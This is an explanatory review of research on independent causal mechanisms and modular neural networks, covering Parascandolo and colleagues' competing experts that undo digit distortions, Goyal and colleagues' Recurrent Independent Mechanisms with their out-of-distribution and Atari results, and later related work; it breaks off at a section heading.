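# Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms and Recurrent Independent Mechanisms: Bernhard Schölkopf's work on modular neural networks

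## Independent causal mechanisms and the argument for modular networks

Causal inference is the study of how to identify causes and effects from data. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, came to it from statistical learning theory in the mid-2000s. Two papers he co-authored apply one of its ideas to neural networks, namely that the world produces data through independent processes. If so, a network built from separate parts, one for each process, might cope better with unfamiliar data than a monolithic network, which has no such division.

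Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, made small networks compete to undo distortions of handwritten digits. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, split a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, into parts that run mostly on their own. Giambattista Parascandolo led the 2018 work, and Anirudh Goyal led the 2019 work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with Yoshua Bengio and Schölkopf as equal supervisors. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, recalls that Bengio wanted deep learning to disentangle the underlying factors that make data vary, while he himself argued that this was a causal question, and writes that their opinions had converged by 2019.

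### Mechanisms and the causal factorization

A mechanism is a process in the world that produces one variable from its causes, such as the cooling of air with height. The word also refers to one kind of change to the data, such as shifting an image to the left.

To write a system of variables down, draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The variables with arrows into xⱼ are its parents. Provided that the arrows form no loops and the variables share no hidden causes, their joint probability splits into one factor per variable:

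p(x) = p(x₁, …, x_d) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

Each factor gives the probability distribution of one variable given its parents and corresponds to one mechanism. Schölkopf calls this the causal factorization. The rules of probability permit many other factorizations, since one can list the variables in any order and condition each on those after it. All of these describe a fixed dataset equally well, but they are no longer equivalent when the data change.

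In a 2017 textbook, Schölkopf, Jonas Peters and Dominik Janzing use the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature. The two countries have their stations at different heights, but air cools with height in much the same way in both. To illustrate this with invented figures, we can class each station as high or low and as warm or cold, and compare a country with few high stations to one with many.

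| Quantity | Lower country | Higher country |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a station is high | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability that a low station is cold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability that a high station is cold | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability that a station is cold | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Probability that a cold station is high | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Probability that a warm station is high | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The top three rows give the causal factorization, p(altitude) × p(temperature | altitude). The bottom three give the reverse factorization, p(temperature) × p(altitude | temperature), and can be calculated from the top three. In the lower country, the fraction of stations that are cold is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. The fraction that are both cold and high is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so a cold station is high with probability 0.18/0.34, or about 0.53. In the higher country, the same calculation gives 0.54/0.62,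 or about 0.87.

Moving between the countries changes one of the three numbers in the causal factorization and all three in the reverse one. A rule for predicting temperature from altitude therefore works in both countries, but a rule for guessing altitude from temperature has to change, because a cold station is about as likely to be high as low in the first country and very probably high in the second. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses this asymmetry to find the direction of the arrows. The method counts how many factors change between environments under each candidate graph and prefers the graph with fewer changes. Here, one factor changes if altitude causes temperature, and two change if temperature causes altitude.

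### What "independent" means

The independent causal mechanisms principle is the assumption that the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other" (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, 2021). Changing one mechanism therefore leaves the others unchanged. If Austria moved all its weather stations uphill, for example, air would still cool with height at the same rate. Knowing one mechanism also gives no information about another, so one could not work out how fast air cools from a complete list of station heights.

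This independence is a relation between mechanisms and is easily confused with statistical independence between variables. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, but the distribution of altitudes is independent of the rule that determines temperature from altitude. The distinction matters for network design. Much research on "disentangled" representations had looked for high-level variables that are statistically independent, but Goyal and colleagues explicitly drop the assumption that they are. To explain why, Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a fork on the table makes a knife more likely, yet one would want a network to represent them as separate objects.

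The information condition needs a formal definition, and ordinary statistics does not readily supply one. Correlation needs repeated samples, and there is only one rule by which air cools. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, therefore measured information by length of description. Write each mechanism out as a string of bits x. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a tiny K, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a K of about a million, because no program does much better than listing them. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is then

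I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. It counts the bits saved by describing the two together. If two mechanisms take 1,000 bits each and 2,000 bits jointly, the saving is zero and they are independent. If 1,400 bits suffice for both, they share 600.

Janzing and Schölkopf give an example of a violation. A fair coin X sets the centre of a bell curve to one of two places, and a number Y is drawn from that curve. The setup has three parameters: the midpoint μ between the two centres, the distance λ of each centre from the midpoint, and the width σ. In the causal direction, the coin needs no parameters and the rule for Y needs all three, so the two descriptions have nothing in common. In the other direction, the distribution of Y has two humps and takes μ, λ and σ to describe, while the probability of X given Y is an S-shaped curve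 with its middle at μ and a steepness set by λ/σ². The description of the humps therefore already determines the S-curve. Anyone who believes that Y causes X has to accept as a coincidence that the S-curve sits exactly between the humps and has exactly the right slope. If the curve were slightly different, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves.

The definition is hard to apply in practice because no algorithm computes K in general, and the equations hold only up to a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. For actual objects, Janzing and Schölkopf leave open how small a value counts as "near zero", and compare the choice to setting the cutoff in a statistical test. They discuss computable substitutes, but the training method of Parascandolo and colleagues does not minimize any measure of dependence between mechanisms.

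The definition also fits the 2018 experiment rather loosely. Eight of its ten distortions are shifts by four pixels, each in a different direction. An upward shift followed by a shift down and to the left is a shift to the left. The paper's appendix treats being able to imitate one mechanism by applying another plus a simple extra step as a sign that the two are closely related. The shifts do satisfy the influence condition, since one could lengthen the leftward shift without changing the upward one. What follows probably relies mostly on the influence condition.

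### The argument in four premises

A module is a part of a neural network with its own parameters. The case for building networks out of modules, which runs through several of these papers, comes to four premises:

1. The data come from independent mechanisms.
2. When the data shift, usually only a few of the mechanisms have changed.
3. A network whose modules match the mechanisms keeps working after such a shift, or needs repair only in the modules concerned.
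4. Competition between modules, and sparse activation (updating only some of them at each step), produce that match during training.

Premise 1 applies the principle of independent causal mechanisms to whatever data the network will process. Goyal and colleagues motivate it with the example of two moving balls. Each follows its own course, though the Earth's gravity acts on both, and they interact strongly only when they collide. Because this independence is approximate, Goyal and colleagues let their modules exchange information.

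Premise 2 is called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Schölkopf and colleagues describe it both as a consequence of the principle and as consistent with it, and the weaker description seems right. Independence means that a change in one mechanism does not change the others, but several can still change at once for separate reasons. Moving from Austria to Peru changes the spread of station heights and also the temperature at any given height, because Peru is nearer the equator. Sparse shifts need the further assumption that each mechanism changes rarely.

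They also need the right variables. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger moving and a cube falling as a result. The change is small when described by the positions of the finger and cube but large when described by pixels, and a change of camera angle or lighting can alter every pixel. A network that takes in pixels therefore has to find suitable variables before it can use premise 2.

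The reasoning behind premise 3 is the same as in the altitude table. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) makes the general point that after a shift, a causal model needs adapting only in part, while a model factored in some other way needs retuning throughout. A module need not physically resemble its mechanism. Schölkopf's example is daylight, whose brightness varies over several orders of magnitude. A visual system could handle this with a single gain control that evens out brightness, instead of a separate face recognizer for every lighting condition. The gain control would correspond to the lighting mechanism in its role, but would work nothing like the sun and clouds. Similarly, the 2018 modules learn to reverse their mechanisms.

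Whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question, and Schölkopf and colleagues present the robustness of modular structures as speculation. The setup in the appendix to the 2019 paper complicates the argument, because the modules pass their results to a shared output network, which can fail in a new environment even if the modules still work.

An obvious alternative is to train one very large network on very varied data. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that, in the short term, bigger models and datasets often do well on benchmarks for shifted data. But they argue that nobody can check in advance that the training data were varied enough, and that if they were not, the error on an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. That is a fair point about guarantees, but it also applies to a modular network whenever premise 1 or 2 is false. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases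 for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, treat built-in assumptions as a kind of substitute for training data, and expect the advantage of even good assumptions to shrink as datasets grow. So if modularity helps, it should help most where examples from the new situation are scarce.

Premise 4 explains where the match comes from. An ordinary recurrent network is unlikely to find it unaided. Goyal and colleagues consider one that has to model k completely separate processes. To keep them apart in its memory, the network would have to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero, which is half of them for two processes and 90 per cent for ten. Dividing the network into modules beforehand removes most of those connections. Competition then determines which module handles which process. When several modules compete for an example and only the winner learns from it, the winner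 gets better at examples of that kind. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that because independent mechanisms contain no information about each other, training a module on one does not improve its performance on the next, so another module can win that one. This argument depends on premise 1, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge when they say that competition tends to produce independent modules provided that independent mechanisms generated the training data.

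A network can therefore have modules that don't match mechanisms. The architecture guarantees that the modules exist, but whether they match mechanisms depends on training. One module may handle several mechanisms while others sit almost unused, a failure known as collapse, or several modules may share a single mechanism. Specialization is the degree to which each module handles one mechanism and no other. The 2019 paper makes the distinction between modules and mechanisms easy to miss, because Goyal and colleagues use "mechanism" both for processes in the world and for the modules meant to model them, as they acknowledge in a note. Good performance on shifted data doesn't establish specialization either, because a modular network differs from a monolithic one in other ways, such as having fewer connections, and any of these could account for better scores. To support premises 3 and 4 together,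 an experiment has to show that the modules specialized and that their specialization improved performance.

### Four kinds of out-of-distribution test

Out-of-distribution generalization means good performance on test data that differ systematically from the training data. Schölkopf and colleagues define it as a small expected error, E[loss(Y, g(X))], where g is the trained network, X the input and Y the correct output, with the average taken over a distribution other than the training one. If that other distribution could be anything at all, no method would have a chance, so they restrict it to what one can reach by changing mechanisms in a causal graph. That still leaves room for very different tests:

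- A familiar mechanism acts on new content. Parascandolo and colleagues trained their modules on distorted digits and tried them on letters with the same distortions.
- Familiar mechanisms appear in a new combination. Each training image in the 2018 experiment had one distortion, and some test images had three.
- The sequence is longer, or the number of objects is different. Goyal and colleagues trained networks on four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight.
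- A new mechanism appears, one that no module met in training.

Testing a module on new content is the most direct way to tell whether it has learned its mechanism or only the appearance of the things the mechanism usually acts on. New combinations of mechanisms are a harder test, because each module must also work on inputs that other mechanisms have altered, which it never had to do before. Goyal and Bengio point out that such combinations can have zero probability under the training distribution, so even infinite training data would never include one.

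Tests that change the sequence length or the number of objects are harder to interpret because the mechanisms stay the same. A network may pass simply because it retains information over a long delay, which many designs could do without any module matching a mechanism.

If the four premises hold, the network should at first fail on a new mechanism, since no module has been trained on it, but the damage should stay local. Testing this would mean freezing the existing modules, training one more on the new mechanism alone, and checking whether the network could then handle the new mechanism without getting worse at the old ones.

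## Competing experts that learn to undo image distortions

The case for modular networks relies on competition to match modules to mechanisms, which is easiest to check on a dataset with hand-made mechanisms. Parascandolo and colleagues made one from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They left half of the training images clean and distorted each of the others in one of ten ways: a shift by four pixels in one of eight directions, an inversion of light and dark, or added random noise. The training program receives the clean digits and the shuffled distorted ones as two separate sets, with no record of which distortion each image underwent and no clean originals of the distorted images.

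The aim is to train a set of small networks, called experts, that each undo one distortion. If the images were labeled by distortion, one could simply train a separate network on each group. Because they are not labeled, competition between the experts has to sort them.

### The training procedure

Each expert takes in an image and puts out an image. A further network, the discriminator, takes in an image and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles a clean digit. Training goes as follows:

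1. Train every expert to return distorted images unchanged. This is the identity initialization.
2. Draw a batch of 32 distorted images and a batch of clean ones.
3. Run every expert on every distorted image.
4. Score all the outputs with the discriminator.
5. For each image, pick the expert whose output scored highest and adjust its parameters to raise that score. Leave the other experts as they are.
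6. Adjust the discriminator to give clean digits higher scores and the outputs of all the experts, losers included, lower ones.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one iteration, and a run has 2,000 of them. In symbols, the experts' parameters θ₁, …, θ_N′ solve

θ₁\*, …, θ_N′\* = argmax E_{x′∼Q} [ maxⱼ c(E_θⱼ(x′)) ]

where x′ is an image from the distorted pile Q, E_θⱼ is expert j, N′ is the number of experts and c is the discriminator's score. The competition comes from the inner maximum. Only the best output for each image counts, so an expert that comes second on every distortion adds nothing to the total.

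To follow this through, suppose that three experts have drifted slightly apart and that two distorted 7s arrive. The scores are invented.

| Expert | What it currently does | Score on a noisy 7 | Score on a 7 shifted left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moves the image right | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B | Moves the image up | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| C | Removes some noise | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Expert C wins the noisy 7, and the update makes it better at removing noise. Experts A and B learn nothing from that image. Expert A wins the shifted 7 and gets better at shifting images to the right. The next noisy digit will probably go to C again, by a wider margin. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to give all six outputs lower scores, so C will need to produce a cleaner digit to score 0.40 again.

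The objective does not compare an expert's output with the input digit, so an expert that turned noisy 7s into clean 1s could in principle score just as well. Identity initialization makes this less likely, because each expert starts by returning its input unchanged. The experts' five layers of 3-by-3 filters also help, because each output pixel depends only on an 11-by-11 window of the input, which is too small to hold a whole digit.

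### Results on the digits

In the main experiment, Parascandolo and colleagues used ten experts for the ten distortions. In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one distortion. In the other three, one expert learned to undo two distortions and another learned to undo none.

To check that the experts recovered the right digits, the team gave their outputs to a classifier already trained on ordinary MNIST. It recognized about 99 per cent of clean test digits but only 40 per cent of distorted ones. After the experts had processed the distorted digits, accuracy rose almost to the level for clean ones, and it did so within about 600 iterations. So the experts were not swapping one digit for another. The team then varied the set-up:

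| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| 64 clean digits instead of 30,000 | Every expert still specialized; outputs were less sharp; classifier accuracy 96% |
| 16 experts | Six won no images at all; accuracy as good as with ten |
| 6 experts | Some took several distortions; accuracy at most 72% |
| Experts with two or four times as many filters | At most two experts took two distortions each |
| No identity initialization | One arguably good run in ten |
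| A single network instead of experts | No more than one distortion undone |

The result with 16 experts is encouraging because in practice nobody knows the number of mechanisms beforehand. One can start with too many experts and discard the idle ones.

Identity initialization was essential. When the experts started from random parameters, even the best run had only eight experts that each specialized in one distortion, while one handled two and one handled none. Training five times as long did not help. One expert may happen to score best on many distortions at the start and so receive most of the training, leaving the others unable to catch up. Maeda (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Image Blind Denoising via Competition of Experts*, had the same problem when training experts to remove noise from photographs, and avoided it by training one expert on all the data and copying it to the rest before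 the competition began. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) proves, for two experts under simplified assumptions, that an arbitrarily small early advantage can grow until one expert receives everything. Starting the experts equal is therefore probably not enough. Training on one distortion must also do little to improve an expert on the others, or the expert that gets ahead on one would get ahead on all.

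The single-network result has held up less well. Parascandolo and colleagues trained single networks of three sizes, the largest with about twice as many parameters as all ten experts together. The networks learned to invert contrast but did badly on everything else, though the team acknowledged that careful tuning might change this. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simpler and Stronger Baselines for All-in-One Image Restoration*, trained one network without separate experts to remove noise, haze and rain. It averaged 32.93 decibels, where a higher score means the output is closer to the clean image, against 32.73 for a model built from experts. When blur and poor lighting were added to the task, the model built from experts scored slightly higher, 30.58 to 30.43. The network of Du and colleagues is far larger and learned from pairs of distorted and clean images, so its task was easier.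 Still, a single network can clearly learn to undo several distortions, and the 2018 result shows only that small networks had trouble doing so without paired images.

### New alphabets and stacked distortions

Parascandolo and colleagues write that the learned mechanisms "generalize to novel domains". They mean that the experts, trained only on digits, also worked on Omniglot, a collection of letters from many alphabets, with the same ten distortions. Each expert applied its own correction to every letter it received, even when the letter needed a different one. The evidence is a set of example images, with no accuracy figure.

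This tests familiar mechanisms on new content and shows that the experts had not simply memorized digits. But their design made success likely. The filters apply the same rule at every position, and undoing a four-pixel shift only requires copying each pixel from four places away, which works on any picture. Removing noise is harder because the expert needs some knowledge of the underlying image. But letters consist of pen strokes much like those in digits, so photographs would have been a harder test. The team also says that one can add experts after training, but reports no experiment that introduces a new distortion.

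Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms tested a new combination of distortions on Omniglot letters, which had added noise, inverted contrast and a shift up and to the left. Applying the three matching experts one after another recovered the letters. For simplicity, the researchers assumed they knew which distortions were present and chose the experts by hand. The discriminator might well have failed to choose correctly, because the letter still has two distortions after the correct first step, and the discriminator was never trained to prefer an image with two distortions to one with three.

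In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) studied stacking more thoroughly. They trained image classifiers on undistorted images and on six single distortions, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six. Networks with a separate module for each distortion beat monolithic ones in almost every comparison, although some of their results were much worse with a different random seed. Here too, the experimenters had to specify which distortions each test image contained. Mason and colleagues also chained together networks that restore the image itself, as the 2018 experts do. These did rather poorly on two or three distortions, largely because the outcome depended on the order of the steps, but often beat every other method on longer combinations.

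Distortions that occur together can also change each other's effects. In *Beyond Additive Composition*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the change that haze and snow together make to an image with the sum of the changes each makes alone. In an image encoder's internal representation, the sum was off by 33.0 per cent of the combined change for haze and snow, and by 35.7 per cent for haze and rain. In a controlled test, a fixed amount of darkening had less effect when the snow was thicker, while a fixed amount of snow had more effect when the image was darker.

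The mechanisms can still be independent despite this. Shifting an image and inverting its contrast also have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, yet neither operation alters the other. But when effects combine this way, an expert trained only on snow has to handle snow that looks different in the dark.

### Are the eight shifts independent?

The shifts are an awkward case for the independent causal mechanisms principle, because one can make some of them by combining others. The paper's appendix counts two mechanisms as independent if knowing one does not shorten the description of the other:

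K(y) = K(y | x\*)

Here K is description length, as before, and x\* is the shortest program for x. Let x be the shift to the left and y the shift down and to the left. A program for y written from scratch needs instructions for moving an image and two displacements. Someone who already has the program for x needs only a short addition to produce y. The lengths of such short programs could differ by less than the constant up to which the equation holds, so the equation can't strictly decide this case, but the two shifts clearly have something in common.

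The training results also support this. In the run that Parascandolo and colleagues plot, one expert worked on both the left shift and the left-and-down shift until iteration 750, when another expert took over one of them. In the experiment with six experts, one ended up handling the left, left-and-down and left-and-up shifts.

This is unsurprising given the geometry. A digit shifted diagonally is about 5.7 pixels from its proper place, and an expert that moves everything four pixels to the right brings it to within 4 pixels. Learning to undo the left shift therefore probably helps with the diagonal one. That conflicts with the paper's explanation of why experts specialize, which assumes that learning to undo one distortion doesn't help with another.

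Parascandolo and colleagues write that the method "works if the data generating process contains independent mechanisms in the first place". The eight shifts meet this condition loosely at best, but the experts still separated them in most runs, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. It may be enough that the shifts require incompatible corrections. No single movement undoes two of them, so an expert that compromises between two directions will lose to one that specializes in either.

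Experts can also divide up data that contains no distinct mechanisms, so an expert's share of the data need not correspond to a mechanism. Maeda trained experts on images damaged by random noise and compression, both of which varied continuously in strength. The experts still divided up the range, and adding more experts produced finer slices. Maeda criticizes the 2018 method for implicitly assuming that distortions are distinctly different from each other, an assumption that rules out many practical uses.

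Mashhadi and Nowaczyk (2023), in *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks*, question whether full independence is desirable. They argue that related mechanisms should inform one another, because if one's concept of a shift to the right changes, the concept of a shift to the left may have to change too. This seems right for shifts. Eight separate experts have to learn the same operation eight times, while a network that had learned shifting in general would need only a direction and a distance.

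### Later work on competition

Mashhadi and Nowaczyk also concluded that the discriminator was the limiting part of the 2018 system. When they replaced it with an oracle that assigned images to experts by their known distortions, the experts undid one-pixel and five-pixel shifts about equally well, with classifier accuracy between 96.9 and 97.2 per cent. With a real discriminator, the experts still separated five-pixel shifts but never two-pixel ones, even with many more iterations. When the distortion is slight, every expert's output looks like a plausible digit, so the discriminator's scores are a poor guide to which expert should win.

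Their remedy is to force the experts apart. At one layer, the system takes the experts' internal outputs u₁, u₂, … in order and removes from each whatever it has in common with the earlier ones:

vₖ = uₖ − Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₖ₎ [(vᵢ · uₖ)/(vᵢ · vᵢ)] vᵢ

For example, if the first expert's output is (1, 0) and the second's is (3, 4), the second becomes (0, 4), which is perpendicular to the first. A separate relocation rule applies when some experts have won no images. It gives one of them the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of the images held by the expert that appears most likely to be handling several distortions.

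With orthogonalization, the experts separated two-pixel shifts. On the original kind of task, with both techniques, they specialized about 3.5 times faster on average, while training took about 10 per cent more time. The speed comparison covered only five runs of at most 200 iterations each, and the older method might have converged in the two runs where it failed if they had continued longer. Its failure to separate two-pixel shifts is stronger evidence than the speed comparison.

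The remedy makes the experts less modular, because removing the first one changes what all the later ones compute while the orthogonalization layer is in place. The relocation rule also assumes that every expert should have work to do, whereas in 2018 it was useful for surplus experts to stay idle. The experts now interact, but only in a way that makes them differ. An expert on left shifts still cannot learn anything from one on right shifts, so the experiments do not test that argument.

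Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, apply competition inside an image classifier. They do not cite the 2018 paper, but the idea is similar. They divide a layer of 512 neurons into groups. For each image, the group with the strongest response wins and the others are set to zero, so the classification error updates only the winning group. Two extra training terms favour a clear winner for each image and even use of the groups across images. Without the second term, all images can end up in one group.

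With four groups and 100 classes of photographs, accuracy was 57.8 per cent, against 58.8 per cent for an ordinary network. The identity of the winning group provided 0.65 nats of information about the image's class, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 when an ordinary network was divided the same way. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

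Rossigneux and Haroun then switched off one group at a time and compared how much accuracy fell on that group's own classes with how much it fell on all others. In one layer the difference was 11.0 percentage points, hardly more than the 10.6 they found in an ordinary network. In the next layer it was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. So the groups specialize, but how much this affects the network's output depends on the layer.

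However, these groups correspond to kinds of content, not to processes that change an image. The results therefore support competition as a way to produce specialization but do not show that it finds mechanisms. Rossigneux and Haroun describe their setting as deliberately controlled and leave larger models to future work. Most of their experiments divide a single layer and none divides more than three, which they consider too few to claim modular computation throughout a network.

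## Recurrent Independent Mechanisms: how the network works and what its tests showed

The 2018 experts each processed one image at a time and never exchanged information. Goyal and colleagues designed their network, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs), for sequences such as video, in which several processes run at once and sometimes interact. Several of its modules can be active at the same step, and they can read from one another. Whether a module becomes active depends on how strongly it attends to the input, not on a discriminator.

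### One time step

Each module k has a state hₖ, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. It also has its own LSTM or GRU, standard kinds of recurrent unit that compute a new state from the old state and the current input.

Modules choose what to read through attention. The reader produces a list of numbers called a query, and every item it could read has a key and a value. A function called softmax turns the matches between the query and the keys into positive weights that add up to 1. The reader then receives the average of the values, weighted accordingly. One time step has four stages:

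1. Every module reads from the input. The network adds a row of zeros, the null row, to the input to form a matrix X. Module k computes Aₖ = softmax(hₖQₖ(XK)ᵀ/√d) XV, where Qₖ, K and V are learned matrices and d is the length of a key.
2. The network activates the k_A modules that put the least weight on the null row.
3. Each active module updates its state with its own recurrent unit: h̃ₖ = LSTMₖ(hₖ, Aₖ). Every other module keeps its state, so h̃ₖ = hₖ.
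4. Each active module reads from all the modules, including inactive ones, and adds the result to its state: new hₖ = h̃ₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼUⱼh̃ⱼ. The weights wₖⱼ come from matching module k's query with module j's key, and Uⱼ is another learned matrix.

Inactive modules remain readable in stage 4 because they may hold something from earlier in the sequence that an active module now needs.

Suppose that the network has six modules of 100 units, that three are active at each step, and that the input is a single item, such as one digit. The null row consists of zeros, so its key is also zero and its match score is zero for any query. A module whose query scores s against the real input therefore puts a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) on it and the rest on the null row. With invented scores, this gives:

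| Module | Score for the input | Weight on the input | Weight on the null row | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | No |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Yes |
| 6 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |

Modules 1, 3 and 5 update their states, while the 300 numbers in modules 2, 4 and 6 stay unchanged. Module 1 may then read something that module 6 stored many steps ago. The number of active modules is fixed, so three would update even if all six put most of their weight on the null row.

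An ordinary recurrent network with 600 units needs 600 × 600 = 360,000 weights for each matrix that carries its state forward. Dividing the units into six separate modules of 100 reduces this to 6 × 100 × 100 = 60,000, a sixth as many. The attention stages add weights, so the reduction for the whole network is smaller. The implementation also doesn't reduce computation in stage 3, because it calculates an update for every module and then discards the updates for inactive modules.

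The loss measures only the error on the task, such as predicting the next frame of a video. It has no term that rewards the modules for being independent or dividing up the work. In slides for a 2021 talk, Goyal and colleagues list diversity among the modules as a requirement, but the design can encourage it only indirectly, through separate parameters, competition and limited communication.

The competition is also less direct than in 2018, when the expert with the best output won. Here the network selects the winners before they process the input, and a strong match between a module's query and the input doesn't guarantee that the module will process it well. Training has to make the modules with the strongest matches also the ones that process the input well. A module that never became active would never learn to process input, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

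### Tests on shifted data

Most of the comparisons are with an LSTM that is not divided into modules. These are the main ones for which Goyal and colleagues give numbers:

| Task | Change at test time | Kind of shift | RIMs | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying ten digits after a gap | Gap of 200 steps instead of 50 | Longer sequence | Error 0.00 | Error 3.56 |
| Recognizing digits pixel by pixel | 19×19 pixels instead of 14×14 | Longer sequence | 73.4% correct | 52.2% correct |
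| Same | 24×24 pixels instead of 14×14 | Longer sequence | 38.1% correct | 21.9% correct |
| Controlling a simulated runner | Disturbed joints | New disturbance | Reward 3,800 | Reward 2,500 |
| Translating English to German | Transcribed talks instead of news and parliamentary text | New content | 23.71 BLEU | 21.32 BLEU |

In the copying task, the network reads ten random digits between 0 and 8, then a run of blanks, then a signal to repeat the digits. The error is the cross-entropy, which is zero when the network gives every correct digit a probability of 1. If this is an average per digit in natural logarithms, guessing evenly among the nine digits would score ln 9, or about 2.20. The LSTM scored 3.56, which is worse than guessing, because it gave too much probability to wrong digits. A Transformer, the attention-based design behind current language models, scored 0.54. The relational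 memory core (RMC), a recurrent network whose memory slots exchange information at every step, scored 0.13, which on the same assumption corresponds to a probability of about 88 per cent for a typical correct digit.

Stage 3 provides a simple possible explanation for the perfect score. A module that stays inactive during the gap keeps its state exactly, so its state is the same after 200 blanks as after 50. The set of active modules did change when the blanks began. Goyal and colleagues describe receiving digits and waiting as two independent temporal patterns, and take the result as evidence that modules specialize in them. But a network without specialized modules could also pass this test if it could store the digits long enough.

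Later work has found other ways to handle longer sequences. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes failures on long sequences to memory states that the network did not encounter in training. About 100 additional training steps with more varied starting states enabled all the recurrent models tested to handle sequences of about 32,000 steps. Keeping a state unchanged does not help when the task requires changing it constantly. In *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, Thornton, Shey and Su (2026) trained RIMs to keep a running sum as a baseline for their own design, and none of ten runs stayed accurate at extreme lengths.

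The digit-recognition results are harder to explain by storage alone. The network reads an image one pixel at a time, so going from 14×14 to 24×24 pixels lengthens the sequence from 196 steps to 576 and changes how many steps separate one row of a pen stroke from the next. Goyal and colleagues expected some modules to stay inactive over the empty parts of the image. At 16×16 pixels the RIMs classified 90.0 per cent of the digits correctly, slightly below the Transformer's 91.2. At 19×19 they led every other network by at least 19 percentage points. At 24×24 they still had the best result, but it was only 38.1 per cent.

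In the bouncing-balls task, the team trained networks on four balls and tested them on six to eight, and also did the reverse. Each network received 15 real frames and then predicted the next 35 from its own earlier predictions. The RIMs' predictions were closer to the true frames than the LSTM's in both directions, and enlarging the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the gap. However, according to the appendix, the error measure is unreliable after about ten predicted frames, so much of the 35-frame comparison is weak evidence. Another version of the task avoids this problem because networks trained on three balls predicted only one frame ahead, for one to six balls. The RIMs again beat both the LSTM and the RMC.

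The team also hid part of the scene behind a "curtain" to test whether the networks could track balls passing behind it. Both the RIMs and the LSTM did this easily.

In an object-picking task, an agent that sees only a few squares ahead has to fetch a particular object from among others. When the team added distracting objects that had not appeared in training, the RIMs did much better than the LSTM, though not perfectly. Some of that gap reflects how well each had learned the original task, because the RIMs had been perfect with the familiar distractors and the LSTM had done poorly.

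The translation test also involved a shift to new content, and the RIMs and the LSTM had similar numbers of parameters. Training on English to French as well as English to German raised the RIMs' score from 23.71 to 24.23 and lowered the LSTM's from 21.32 to 20.37. The Transformer's score stayed at about 22.9. These results fit the idea that separate modules keep one task from interfering with another, although the differences are small and have no error ranges.

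The clearest comparison uses the half-cheetah, a simulated runner. The networks learned from images to imitate an expert controller, and under training conditions their rewards were almost the same, at 5,300 for the RIMs and 5,400 for the LSTM. When the team added noise to the joints, the RIMs kept about 72 per cent of their reward and the LSTM 46 per cent. This test comes closest to introducing a new mechanism, since the body still moves by the same physics but an unfamiliar disturbance acts on it. The team did not test whether the noise disrupted only some of the modules.

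### Scores on Atari games

For each Atari game, Goyal and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train one agent with an LSTM and another with RIMs in its place, then compared their scores on that same game. They argue that reinforcement learning involves its own shifts in data, because an agent that improves reaches situations it has not seen before. That is true, but a higher score could equally come from faster learning or better memory.

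The RIMs scored higher in 35 of the 41 games in the paper's table, lower in five and the same in one. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Game | LSTM | RIMs |
|---|---|---|
| Zaxxon | 200 | 15,000 |
| Demon Attack | 26,320 | 230,324 |
| Asterix | 3,090 | 21,040 |
| Breakout | 593 | 590 |
| Krull | 10,000 | 7,900 |
| Kangaroo | 13,000 | 1,800 |

In Demon Attack, the player must choose between shooting at distant aliens and dodging fire from near ones. The team suggests that activating different modules helps the agent switch between the two, but did not test this. They also do not explain the large loss in Kangaroo.

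An experiment on transfer between games is more relevant to generalization, though the team calls it very preliminary. They trained networks on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest and tested whether the learned features helped with twelve other games. The RIMs' features helped in nine games and hurt in three, while an LSTM's features helped in only three. Progressive networks, an earlier design made for this kind of transfer, helped in eight and hurt in two, so the RIMs' advantage over a specialized method was slight.

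### What produced the gains

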